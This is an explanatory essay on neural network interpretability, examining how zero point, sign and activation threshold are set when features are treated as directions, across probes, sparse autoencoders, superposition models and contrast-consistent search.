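# Zero point, sign and activation threshold when neural network features are defined as directions

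## What a direction leaves unspecified

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents in its internal numbers, such as a word being a verb or a passage being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside these networks, usually identify a feature with a direction in the space of those numbers. This is convenient because they can look for a direction, measure how far the network's state extends along it, and push the state further to see how the output changes. But a direction specifies only an orientation. To say that a word has the feature, has twice as much of it as another word, or has its opposite, researchers also need a zero point, a rule for negative values and a threshold, which vary between methods.

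### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation vector*. A list of d numbers describes both a point in d-dimensional space and an arrow to that point from the origin, where all d numbers are zero. In transformers, the usual architecture for language models, researchers most often study the *residual stream*, a running sum to which each layer adds its output.

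Let r be a vector of length 1 along some direction. The *projection* of an activation vector x onto r is the dot product r·x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This number is large when x extends far along r, zero when x is at a right angle to r, and negative when the angle between them is wider than that. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the common interpretation, which is that the position of x along the direction reflects how salient the feature is in the input.

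In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the idea its standard form. They called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. Each feature has a direction W and a value x, and the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over the features present. They expected representations to be linear partly because a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step. Their formula for the activation vector has no constant term, so taken literally, it puts the vector exactly at the origin when every feature is zero. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, loosened this in an aside in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he wrote that a bias, meaning a constant vector, can shift the zero point for all features.

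The claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers invoke it only to justify a method, and the formal statements differ in how much they specify. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines a linear feature as a unit-length vector, and the weakest property it lists is that the feature correlates with the projection onto that vector. Subtracting 3 from every projection leaves the correlation unchanged, so this property is compatible with any zero point. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, place a one-dimensional feature in projective space, where r and −r are the same object, so their definition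 does not even specify which end is positive.

### The general formula and its three open choices

"Direction" had long covered two different things, as Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose pointed out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (2024). One is a linear function of the activation vector, with no constant term. The other is an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. To cover both, they split an activation vector into three parts:

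x = v₀ + (a part at right angles to r) + a·r

Here v₀ is a chosen *reference point* and a is the feature's value. Subtract v₀ from both sides and take the dot product with r. The part at right angles vanishes, which leaves

a(x) = r·(x − v₀) / ‖r‖²

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. The division expresses the value in units of r, so a = 1 means one full r away from the reference point. If r has length 1 and v₀ is the origin, a(x) is simply the projection.

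First, a direction does not specify the reference point v₀, which may be the origin, the mean activation over some dataset, the mean over examples without the concept, or a constant found by a training procedure. Only the component of v₀ along r affects the feature's value, so for a single feature the choice comes down to one number, r·v₀. The word "linear" often obscures this choice. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, call an affine map linear because its constant drops out of every statistic they compute on centred data. This is harmless for their statistics, but centring the data sets the reference point to the mean. The definition of the hypothesis proposed by Lee and colleagues includes an explicit constant, which anyone testing the claim may fit freely.

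The direction r also does not determine how to treat the sign of a(x). A researcher can keep negative values as information or replace them with zero. Swapping r for −r flips every sign, which only relabels the feature if both signs count but produces a different feature if only one does. Finally, r does not determine the threshold t, where the feature counts as present when a(x) > t.

Take a direction of length 1 and four tokens whose projections onto it are 2.0, 2.8, 3.1 and 4.5. Their mean is 3.1.

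| Token | Value from the origin | Value from the mean | Projection above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | −1.1 | no |
| Second | 2.8 | −0.3 | no |
| Third | 3.1 | 0 | no |
| Fourth | 4.5 | 1.4 | yes |

Measured from the origin, all four tokens have the feature to some degree, and the fourth has a little over twice as much as the first. Measured from the mean, two tokens are negative and one is at zero. With a threshold of 4, only one token has the feature. The direction and the activation vectors are the same in every column. Moving the zero point from the origin to the mean preserves the tokens' ranking and the gaps between them (the fourth exceeds the first by 2.5 either way), but not their ratios or signs.

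The choice of zero point also affects experiments that delete the feature by setting its value to zero. This moves the first token back along r by 2.0 if the value is measured from the origin, but forward by 1.1 if it is measured from the mean.

Yes-or-no labels cannot separate the reference point from the threshold. A threshold of 4 from the origin selects the same token as a threshold of 0.9 from the mean, and in general, whether a(x) > t depends on t and v₀ only through the sum t‖r‖² + r·v₀. Locating zero therefore requires a test that depends on the size or sign of the value, such as reconstructing the activation vector or an intervention like the deletion above.

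### Difference in means and linear probes

Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, distinguished three things that researchers had been calling by one name: constant differences between word vectors (king minus queen runs parallel to man minus woman), classifiers that detect a concept in the activations, and steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. These three are not guaranteed in advance to agree.

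*Difference in means* belongs with the word differences, and it also serves as a steering vector. Collect activation vectors from examples with the concept and from examples without it, average each group, and subtract:

r = μ₊ − μ₋

Adding the same vector to every activation leaves r unchanged, because the vector cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, but it may shift every projection onto r. Yao, Li and Liu make the general point that translating the whole space doesn't change a displacement. The method therefore gives an orientation and a length but not the location of zero, which users have to add themselves. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues' *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for locating concepts, puts the offset at the origin in the one-dimensional version of difference in means and at the mean of the positive examples in the version for several dimensions. Offsets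 of this kind explained much of the difference in how well methods steered.

A *linear probe* is a classifier with the score

s(x) = w·x + b

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the bias b. Positive scores go to one class and negative scores to the other, so a probe has two sides by construction. Its zero is the boundary between them, a flat surface at right angles to w. In terms of the general formula, the score equals ‖w‖²·a(x) with w in place of r and any point on that boundary as v₀. The bias thus does two jobs, as reference point and as threshold. With w equal to the direction in the example and b = −3.1, the four tokens score −1.1, −0.3, 0 and 1.4; with b = −4, only the last score is positive.

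The meaning of the two sides depends on the labels. Lee and colleagues describe a network that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that distinguished black from white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. High accuracy is also limited evidence. Kutluozen and colleagues showed in a simulation that an untrained network with about a hundred random features allows near-perfect linear readout of the underlying variables, even though those variables account for only a small part of the variation in the network.

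Many studies fit a bias and then discard it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, found that every one separated its training examples perfectly, and then kept only the weight vectors, scaled to length 1. This is reasonable for comparing orientations, but the discarded bias was the only number that set each probe's zero point.

Probe weights and the difference in means can point in different directions, even for the same concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that a probe can give weight to a dimension only because this cancels noise in another. The paper refitted its probes on different subsets of questions and compared the least similar pair of refits. The median cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.82 and 0.84 on two models for the weights, against 0.99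 for the difference in means. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on questions from Twitter and found cosines mostly below 0.7; on a Reddit dataset they were nearer 0.5. Two kinds of trained probe agreed almost perfectly with each other. Probe weights and the difference in means also respond differently to a change of units. If the scale of one coordinate doubles, that coordinate of the difference in means doubles too, but the matching probe weight has to halve to give the same score.

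### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* works without labels. It is a small additional network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a series of them on the 512-number activation vectors of a one-layer transformer and analysed one with 4,096 dictionary entries in detail. Each entry, or *latent*, has an encoder direction eᵢ, which detects, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which writes. The calculation runs as follows:

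1. Subtract the decoder bias b_d, a vector that all latents share, from x.
2. For each latent, take the dot product with its encoder direction and add its own encoder bias bᵢ. The result, eᵢ·(x − b_d) + bᵢ, is the *pre-activation*.
3. Replace negative pre-activations with zero, a rule known as ReLU. What remains is the latent's value fᵢ.
4. Rebuild the activation vector as b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ….

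Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the latent values, which keeps most latents at zero on most tokens. This method includes choices of zero point, sign and activation threshold. Reconstruction starts from b_d rather than from the origin. No latent can be negative, so a latent can add its decoder direction but never subtract it. The encoder bias moves the threshold at which a latent switches on.

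Some later versions skip the first subtraction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines the encoder with a single bias added to the dot product. The detector can be the same either way, because the subtraction only adds a constant, −eᵢ·b_d, which the encoder bias can include.

Suppose a latent's encoder direction is the r of the example, with b_d at zero and an encoder bias of −3.1. The four tokens then get latent values of 0, 0, 0 and 1.4. The two negative values have become zero, and the first token no longer differs from the third. Other firing rules keep the full value of anything above a learned threshold. With no bias and a threshold of 4, such a rule gives 0, 0, 0 and 4.5, so the same token fires more than three times as strongly.

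*Aligned Training* (2026) notes that it is not clear whether a latent's "true" direction is its encoder vector or its decoder vector; in practice, researchers detect concepts with the encoder and steer with the decoder. Doubling the length of an activation vector also doubles its dot product with any encoder direction, so a fixed threshold on the dot product is partly a threshold on length. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared a standard autoencoder with one that scores tokens by cosine, which ignores length. Latents in the standard version that had no close counterpart in the other fired 22 times more on the longest quarter of activation vectors than on the shortest quarter. The corresponding figure for the cosine version was 4.7.

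Researchers can also use a direction from an autoencoder without keeping the autoencoder's other settings. When Sun and colleagues looked for latents that track a token's position in the text, they used the signed projection onto the decoder direction instead of the latent's own value. They suspected that the direction encodes position whether or not the projection exceeds the learned threshold.

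### Four views of a feature

Four views of what a feature is have grown up around these choices.

- On the one-sided view, a feature is a ray: its value starts at zero and grows with the feature's intensity, and there is no negative amount of it.
- On the two-sided view, a feature is an axis, such as male to female, and negative values carry information just as positive ones do.
- On the reference-point view, a feature's value is a displacement from some standard activation, so zero lies wherever that activation lies along the direction.
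- On the threshold view, a feature is a detector, and it is present only when its score passes a learned level.

Choices about the zero point, sign and threshold affect different parts of the formula, and several can be combined. Olah describes features as rays but allows a bias to move their common starting point. *AbsTopK* (2025) lets a latent keep its sign, so one latent can represent two opposing concepts, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent a learned threshold on both sides of zero. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) builds a direction with a chatbot's default persona towards one end and mystical characters towards the other, and caps activations at a percentile of the values in a dataset.

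One disagreement about trained networks is whether the origin is a neutral state or only the point where the coordinates are zero. Another is whether a token far out on the negative side of a "formal" direction is informal, merely not formal, or something unrelated. Some trained autoencoders use two latents for the opposite ends of a single line, which might reflect two features in the network or might happen only because latents cannot take negative values. A threshold could fall in a real gap between tokens with the feature and tokens without it, or it could divide a continuum at a point that suits the training objective.

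## The view that features are one-sided and start at zero

The case for rays starts from the fact that most concepts rarely come up. A language model can recognise a vast number of people, places and topics, and most tokens are unrelated to nearly all of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King and most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head. They presume that less well-known people, such as themselves, account for far fewer than one token in a million. Such a feature should be zero nearly everywhere and positive on the few tokens where it applies. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes a feature for dogs' heads that is zero for most photos and may be large when a photo contains many dogs. A photo can't contain fewer than zero dogs' heads, and it is hard to see what a negative value would mean for a feature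 that represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

A positive value measures different things for different features. Furriness comes in degrees, so a higher value can mean more fur. For entities such as the Golden Gate Bridge and other all-or-nothing properties, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* interprets the size of the activation as strength of representation, roughly how much evidence the input gives for the thing. This weakens the argument for one-sided features a little, because evidence can also count against something. For example, a caption that places a red bridge in Lisbon is evidence against the Golden Gate Bridge. A defender of the one-sided view can answer that negative evidence about the many things unrelated to a token is of little use to a model.

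The argument from rarity only requires that a feature have the same value on every token where it is absent. If that value is −c instead of zero, the feature's contribution to the activation vector, xᵢWᵢ, can be written as −cWᵢ + (xᵢ + c)Wᵢ. The first term is the same for every token, so it can be moved into a constant bias vector, and the new value xᵢ + c is zero whenever the feature is absent. Zero can therefore always mean "absent", as long as the account allows a bias.

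### Signs, parts and wholes

Requiring a feature's values to be zero or positive also fixes which way its direction points, provided the feature is active on at least one token. If negative values are allowed, reversing the direction only relabels the feature, and Yao and colleagues accept this freedom. With non-negative values, only the scale remains free, since doubling the direction's length and halving the feature's values gives the same activation vector.

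Disallowing negative numbers can also change what a method finds. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) used several methods to approximate 2,429 face images, each 19 by 19 pixels, as weighted sums of 49 basis images. Principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, allows negative weights and negative pixels in the basis images. Many of its basis images had no obvious visual meaning, because rebuilding a face involved complex cancellations between positive and negative terms. When Lee and Seung required every weight and every basis-image pixel to be zero or positive, the basis images became parts of faces, including several versions of mouths and noses. Many of the weights also fell to zero, although the training objective did not explicitly reward sparsity.

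They got similar results with text. The method learned 200 groups of related words from word counts in encyclopedia articles. It represented the article on the US Constitution by adding a group containing "supreme" and "court" to one containing "president" and "congress". The word "lead" appeared in two groups, one with "copper" and "steel" and the other with "person" and "rules".

Lee and Seung's result supports the ray view only by analogy. They made both the weights and the basis images non-negative, so nothing in their sums could cancel. But a feature direction in a neural network usually has entries of both signs, so two features with positive values can still cancel each other. They also warned that their method would not find parts in every dataset, and did not claim that non-negativity was sufficient by itself.

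### Addition and scaling

The ray account of neural network features owes most to Olah, who tried to pin down the meaning of "linear representation" in Anthropic's 2024 *Circuits Updates*. He thought that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second claim much deeper and reduced it to two rules:

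- **Composition as addition.** To represent several features at once, the network adds their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling.** To represent a feature more strongly, the network makes its vector longer without turning it.

Scaling a feature's vector up from zero traces out a ray. The ray's direction determines the feature's meaning, and the distance along it determines the intensity. Algebraically, the scaling factor could also be negative. Features are one-sided in this view because it treats the factor as an intensity, which cannot fall below zero.

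Olah's rules also cover features with more than one dimension, and the argument for rays is better for these. Suppose a network placed the twelve months in a circle around zero. Each month would have its own ray, and multiplying January's vector by −1 would give July, which is neither the absence of January nor its negation. Olah said he was not at all confident that any of these definitions would last.

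Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) state the view most explicitly in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They wrote that all features have a magnitude, so "a discrete feature is a one-dimensional ray". They studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last line break.

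Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the model they studied does not store a character count along a single line from few to many, although a linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variance. Ten learned features together covered the curve. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another at 45 to 65. The count depends on which of these features are active, and the distance from zero reflects how confident the model is in its estimate.

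The negative sides of these features are also informative, but they do not represent opposites, because a count such as 45 has no opposite. The decoder directions were similar for neighbouring features, had negative cosine similarity for features further apart along the curve, and had positive similarity again for features further apart still. Certain other counts therefore produce a negative projection onto the 35–55 direction.

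The methods limit how much this supports treating features as rays. The ten features came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose encoder sets negative values to zero, so no feature could have turned out two-sided. The statement about rays is a definition in a footnote. In the main intervention, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different one, which changed the model's line breaks. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve, but the intervention depends only on the difference between the two averages, which is the same wherever zero lies.

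### The toy model of superposition

One-sided features also have a practical advantage for a network with limited room, because two of them can share a single line. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy model of *superposition*, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. The model works as follows:

1. Generate an input x with n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
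2. Compress the input into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, by computing h = Wx. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i.
3. Rebuild the input with the same matrix, transposed: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The vector b contains one bias for each feature.
4. Adjust W and b to minimise the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

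Written out for one feature, the third step is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, and the sum is *interference* from other active features whose directions are not at right angles to Wᵢ.

Without the ReLU, each pair of features adds a penalty proportional to (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². Squaring removes the sign, so directions that point partly apart are penalized as much as directions that point partly together. Under these conditions, representing more than m features never helps, and the model learns the m most important ones, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the penalty when only one feature is active at full strength becomes ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². With no bias, this is zero whenever the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, because the ReLU sets negative interference to zero.

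The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The hidden layer is then the single number h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Input | h | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | correct |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | correct |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | first feature too weak, second lost |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | both lost |
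| (−0.8, 0) | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) | mistaken for the second feature |

The scheme works whenever at most one feature is active and neither is negative. The last row shows why the features must be one-sided. A value of −0.8 on the first feature produces the same h as +0.8 on the second, so no decoder could tell them apart. If the first feature took negative values, the two features could not share a line.

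Whether sharing a line reduces error depends on how often the two features occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and treat both features as equally important. Sharing causes errors only when both are active, which has probability p². The weaker value is then lost from one output and subtracted from the other, so the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, this averages 1/3, so the expected error is p²/3. The alternative is to use the line only for the first feature and always output the second feature's mean, p/2, which gives an expected error equal to the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. With these exact weights, sharing has the lower expected error when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, its error is about 19 times smaller.

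Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses of such solutions and also trained models across a range of sparsities and importances. In both cases, the best solution switched abruptly from one arrangement to the other. They called the shared arrangement *antipodal*, since the two features have opposite directions. Larger models, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, also represented two features per dimension, in antipodal pairs, over a wide range of sparsity. If the data contained features that never occurred together, the models tended to make those features interfere, especially negatively.

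The two features in an antipodal pair need not be related in meaning. One might represent a legal term and the other a beetle species, as long as the two rarely appear together. Finding that −r represents something is therefore no evidence that it represents the opposite of r. The same applies to latents with opposite directions in trained sparse autoencoders.

### What a negative bias adds

The toy model also learns arrangements other than pairs. With five equally important, sparse features and two dimensions, the directions form a pentagon. Features two places apart are separated by 144 degrees, so their interference is negative and disappears. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is about 0.31. If the vectors have length 1 and one feature has the value 0.8, each of its neighbours receives about 0.25 of interference.

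A bias of −0.25 on every output would remove this false signal, because the input to the ReLU would then be just below zero. But it would also reduce the real feature's output from 0.8 to 0.55 and erase a feature whose true value is 0.2. Training gave the models a slight negative bias and changed the lengths of their vectors to compensate for the lost strength.

The training objective also discourages positive biases. When no feature is active, h is zero and each output is ReLU(bᵢ), so a positive bias produces a positive output for a feature that is absent. The exception is a feature the model doesn't represent at all, for which a positive bias equal to the feature's average is the best available estimate.

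In the simple picture of a ray, a feature's value and the projection onto its direction are zero at the same point. With the bias, the feature's value in the input still starts at zero, but the output stays at zero until the projection in the compressed layer passes a positive threshold. A smaller positive projection may be only interference.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this picture on more realistic data. They gave the same kind of autoencoder inputs showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. These inputs are one-sided, since a word is either in the passage or not, but many of the words are correlated, unlike the inputs in most of the original experiments. Interference was useful in many cases. For instance, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The autoencoder could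 hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words in the passage improved the result. When the same kind of context appeared without the word itself, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

These results qualify the toy model in two ways. First, antipodal pairs are one solution among several. In a separate experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle, like months. It arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in antipodal pairs when it had between six and ten, and at right angles when it had twelve. Second, the projection onto a feature's direction measures more than the feature itself. In a passage about Liverpool bands that never mentions the Beatles, the projection onto a Beatles direction could well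 be positive. Zero means "absent" for the output, after the bias and the ReLU, but not for the raw projection.

### An experiment with signed inputs

Elhage and colleagues ran one experiment in which features could be negative. Active features took values between −1 and 1, and the network was trained to output the absolute value |x|. It had an additional ReLU on its hidden layer, so the hidden units were neurons that couldn't go below zero, and it learned separate weights for the two layers.

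With three features and six neurons, the network gave each feature two neurons. One computed ReLU(x), the other computed ReLU(−x), and the output layer added them:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.8, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.8, which add up to the right answer, 0.8. Elhage and colleagues called these the "positive side" and "negative side" neurons. A larger network with 100 features and 40 neurons did the same kind of computation in superposition, with individual neurons used for several features.

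Each feature thus enters the network as an axis and leaves the hidden layer as two rays. This shows that a ReLU layer can easily convert an axis into rays, but not that networks tend to represent features as rays, because the absolute value treats positive and negative inputs alike and a ReLU network has to split the input by sign to compute it. The split also happens in neurons. A transformer's residual stream has no ReLU of its own, so it can carry a signed quantity from layer to layer without splitting it.

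### The assumption of non-negative inputs

The main objection to using the toy model as evidence for rays is that its antipodal pairs depend on the assumption that features are one-sided. Elhage and colleagues chose inputs between 0 and 1, so the model had no signed features to represent. The result shows what a network can do with one-sided features, but not whether language models have them. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they consider the geometric results less likely to carry over than superposition itself.

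Later work has mostly kept the assumption. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) again draws the toy model's inputs from the range 0 to 1, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) retains the ReLU output, which can't reproduce a negative value. The assumption is also built into standard sparse autoencoders, because their latents can't be negative. Repeated success with these methods is therefore only weak evidence that the assumption is true.

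The best reply is that one-sided features can describe a signed quantity without losing anything. Elhage and colleagues hint at this when they suggest analysing the absolute-value network in terms of separate "positive features" and "negative features". Any number x can be split into x⁺ = ReLU(x) and x⁻ = ReLU(−x), so that x = x⁺ − x⁻. The contribution of a signed feature to the activation vector is then

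xW = x⁺W + x⁻(−W)

The features x⁺ and x⁻ form an ideal antipodal pair because they are never active together. In the ray account, an axis is the special case in which the two features sharing a line are opposites. The ray account also covers lines shared by unrelated features, which an account that treats every line as a single axis does not. However, it needs an extra feature for every axis, which *AbsTopK* avoids by letting a latent keep its sign.

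But the reply works partly because it makes the view hard to refute. If any axis can be rewritten as two rays, no pattern of positive and negative values could be evidence against rays. A network that uses a quantity in the same way on both sides of zero could be evidence against them, because splitting the quantity there would serve no purpose.

Prieto and colleagues describe small networks that seem to do this. They distinguish *presence-coding* features, which indicate whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which hold a number such as a coordinate or a cosine. They trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Linear probes on its internal vectors predicted the coordinates of cities the probes had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy was 98%. It fell to 93% when they removed everything except the coordinate directions,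 and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

Olah's second rule does not fit such features. Doubling the vector for a cosine of 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.8, which is a different value and not a stronger instance of the same one. Doubling it again gives 1.6, which isn't a cosine. Splitting the quantity into two rays doesn't help much either. Longitude has no natural zero, unlike a dog's head, which can be absent, so dividing it into an "east" ray and a "west" ray means choosing a meridian. The network only has to subtract one longitude from the other to find which of two cities lies further east, and the subtraction works the same wherever the meridian is.

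## The view that features are two-sided axes

Many of the contrasts people use to describe language seem to run in two directions from any zero point, as longitude does. A verb is in the present or the past tense, a review praises or complains, and "king" differs from "queen" in little besides sex. Moving towards one end of such a contrast means moving away from the other. On the two-sided view, a network stores the contrast as one variable. The sign of its value shows which side a token is on, and the size shows how far the token is from zero.

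A two-sided axis represents a pair of opposites with one direction and one number, where separate rays would need two of each. It also prevents both opposites from being active at once, because a signed number can't be both positive and negative. A network with separate "male" and "female" rays could activate both for the same word and would have to learn not to. This constraint suits some contrasts better than others. A review that praises the acting and criticizes the plot contains plenty of positive and negative sentiment, but on a single axis they cancel, and the review gets the same value near zero as an indifferent one.

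### Defining a concept by pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give an exact version of this view in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as anything about a model's output that can vary while everything else stays fixed. They consider only concepts with two values and give each one an order, such as male⇒female. A set of *counterfactual pairs*, such as (man, woman) and (king, queen), specifies the concept. The two words in each pair differ only in that concept. The order defines what the sign means, so reversing the order reverses the sign.

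Their mathematics concerns the last step of a language model, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word. The text so far gives a vector c, each word y in the vocabulary has a vector u(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(c·u(y)). The concept male⇒female has a linear representation among the word vectors if there is a single vector g such that, for every pair,

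u(female word) − u(male word) = αg, with α > 0

The multiple α can differ from pair to pair, but it must be positive. Queen minus king must therefore point in the same direction as woman minus man, not just lie along the same line. A similar definition in *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) lets α be any real number, so two pairs could point in opposite directions.

To see what the sign of a projection means here, divide the probability of one word by that of the other and take the logarithm:

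log [P(queen) / P(king)] = c·(u(queen) − u(king)) = α(c·g)

The projection of the context vector onto g is positive when "queen" is more likely than "king" to be the next word, negative when "king" is more likely, and zero when the two are equally likely. This zero is unusually well defined. Adding the same vector to every word vector doesn't move it, because the added vector cancels when one word vector is subtracted from the other. If the definition held exactly, every pair would share the same zero, so a context that made "king" and "queen" equally likely would also make "man" and "woman" equally likely. The difference vectors of real pairs are only roughly parallel, so their zeros will differ somewhat.

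Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including tenses, plurals, capital letters and pairs of languages, on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For each concept, they left out one pair of words at a time, averaged the differences over the remaining pairs and projected the left-out difference onto that average. For all the concepts except thing⇒part, the left-out differences lined up with the average much better than differences between random pairs of words did. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated passages from Wikipedia, with French on the negative side and Spanish on the positive side. The male⇒female direction did not separate these passages.

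They also used the directions for steering, by adding g multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. This adjustment was meant to keep a change of sex from also changing, say, the language. After the words "Long live the", LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". With a small multiple of the male⇒female vector it became "Queen", and with the largest multiple the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The theory predicts a change in both directions, but in these experiments they only steered towards the second value of each concept.

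The consistent differences are good evidence for a shared direction, but not for a single variable with two ends. Suppose a model has two separate features, and adds a vector m to male words and a different vector f to female words. The difference between the members of every pair is then f − m, whatever the angle between m and f. Male words also have lower projections onto that difference than female words. Telling an axis from a pair of rays requires a neutral word. If "monarch" contains neither vector, then king minus monarch is m and queen minus monarch is f. These two point in opposite directions if they lie on an axis, and are at roughly a right angle if the features are unrelated. The definition leaves this open on purpose. Veitch said in his talk that concepts of this kind don't need "an ontological status for the model". The paper also deals only with the model's last step, not the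 intermediate layers where researchers usually look for features.

Not every concept has an opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, note that many concepts have no natural contrast, such as whether the output is about an animal, and extend the theory to cover them. No word is the counterpart of "animal" in the way that "queen" is the counterpart of "king". Languages are also hard to fit on a two-sided axis, because there are more than two of them. A Russian text has some projection onto the English⇒French direction, but neither sign describes its language. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that the original framework relies on pairs of single tokens and cannot handle pairs whose contrast is ambiguous.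 They instead compute directions from differences between activation vectors, though still only for concepts with two values.

### How a direction gets its sign

With labelled data, the researcher chooses the sign. A logistic probe turns its score s into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), so swapping the two labels only reverses the sign of the best weights and bias. Swapping the groups in a difference in means turns r into −r. Either method gives a two-sided result for any concept. A probe for dogs' heads gives negative scores to photos of bridges, teapots and empty rooms, which have nothing in common except the lack of a dog. *Do vision models know that three is three?* also points out that a good probe does not show that changing the concept moves activations in a consistent direction.

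Without labels, a method can find an axis but may have no way to tell its ends apart. Principal components analysis looks for the unit vector r that maximises the average of

(r·(x − μ))²

where μ is the mean activation vector. Replacing r with −r changes the sign inside the brackets, and squaring removes it. Both vectors are equally good solutions, and which one the software returns is an accident of the calculation.

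*Contrast-consistent search* has the same ambiguity for a more interesting reason. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out whether a model represents a statement as true without giving the method any correct answers. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
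2. Record the activation vector for each version. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" versions from the "Yes" vectors and the mean of all the "No" versions from the "No" vectors, so that the probe can't simply detect which word was used.
3. Train a probe that turns each vector into a probability of being true. Call the two probabilities for a question p₊ and p₋.
4. Choose the probe's weights and bias to minimise the average of [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

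The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term favours confident outputs by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

For the question "Are cats mammals?", suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". The consistency term of the loss is then 0 and the confidence term is 0.01. Reversing the sign of the weights and the bias turns every probability p into 1 − p, so the reversed probe gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No". Its answer is wrong, but its loss is the same. When the two probabilities don't quite add up to 1, the reversal changes the loss a little, but the change doesn't depend on which answer is right. The objective captures the fact that truth and falsehood exclude each other, which is a symmetric relation.

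In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the ends as true and false and kept the one with the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would have counted as 70% accurate. On this measure the method averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the ends, because true and false aren't symmetric under "and". Joining a true statement to a false one gives a false statement, so the end where these conjunctions fall should be the false one.

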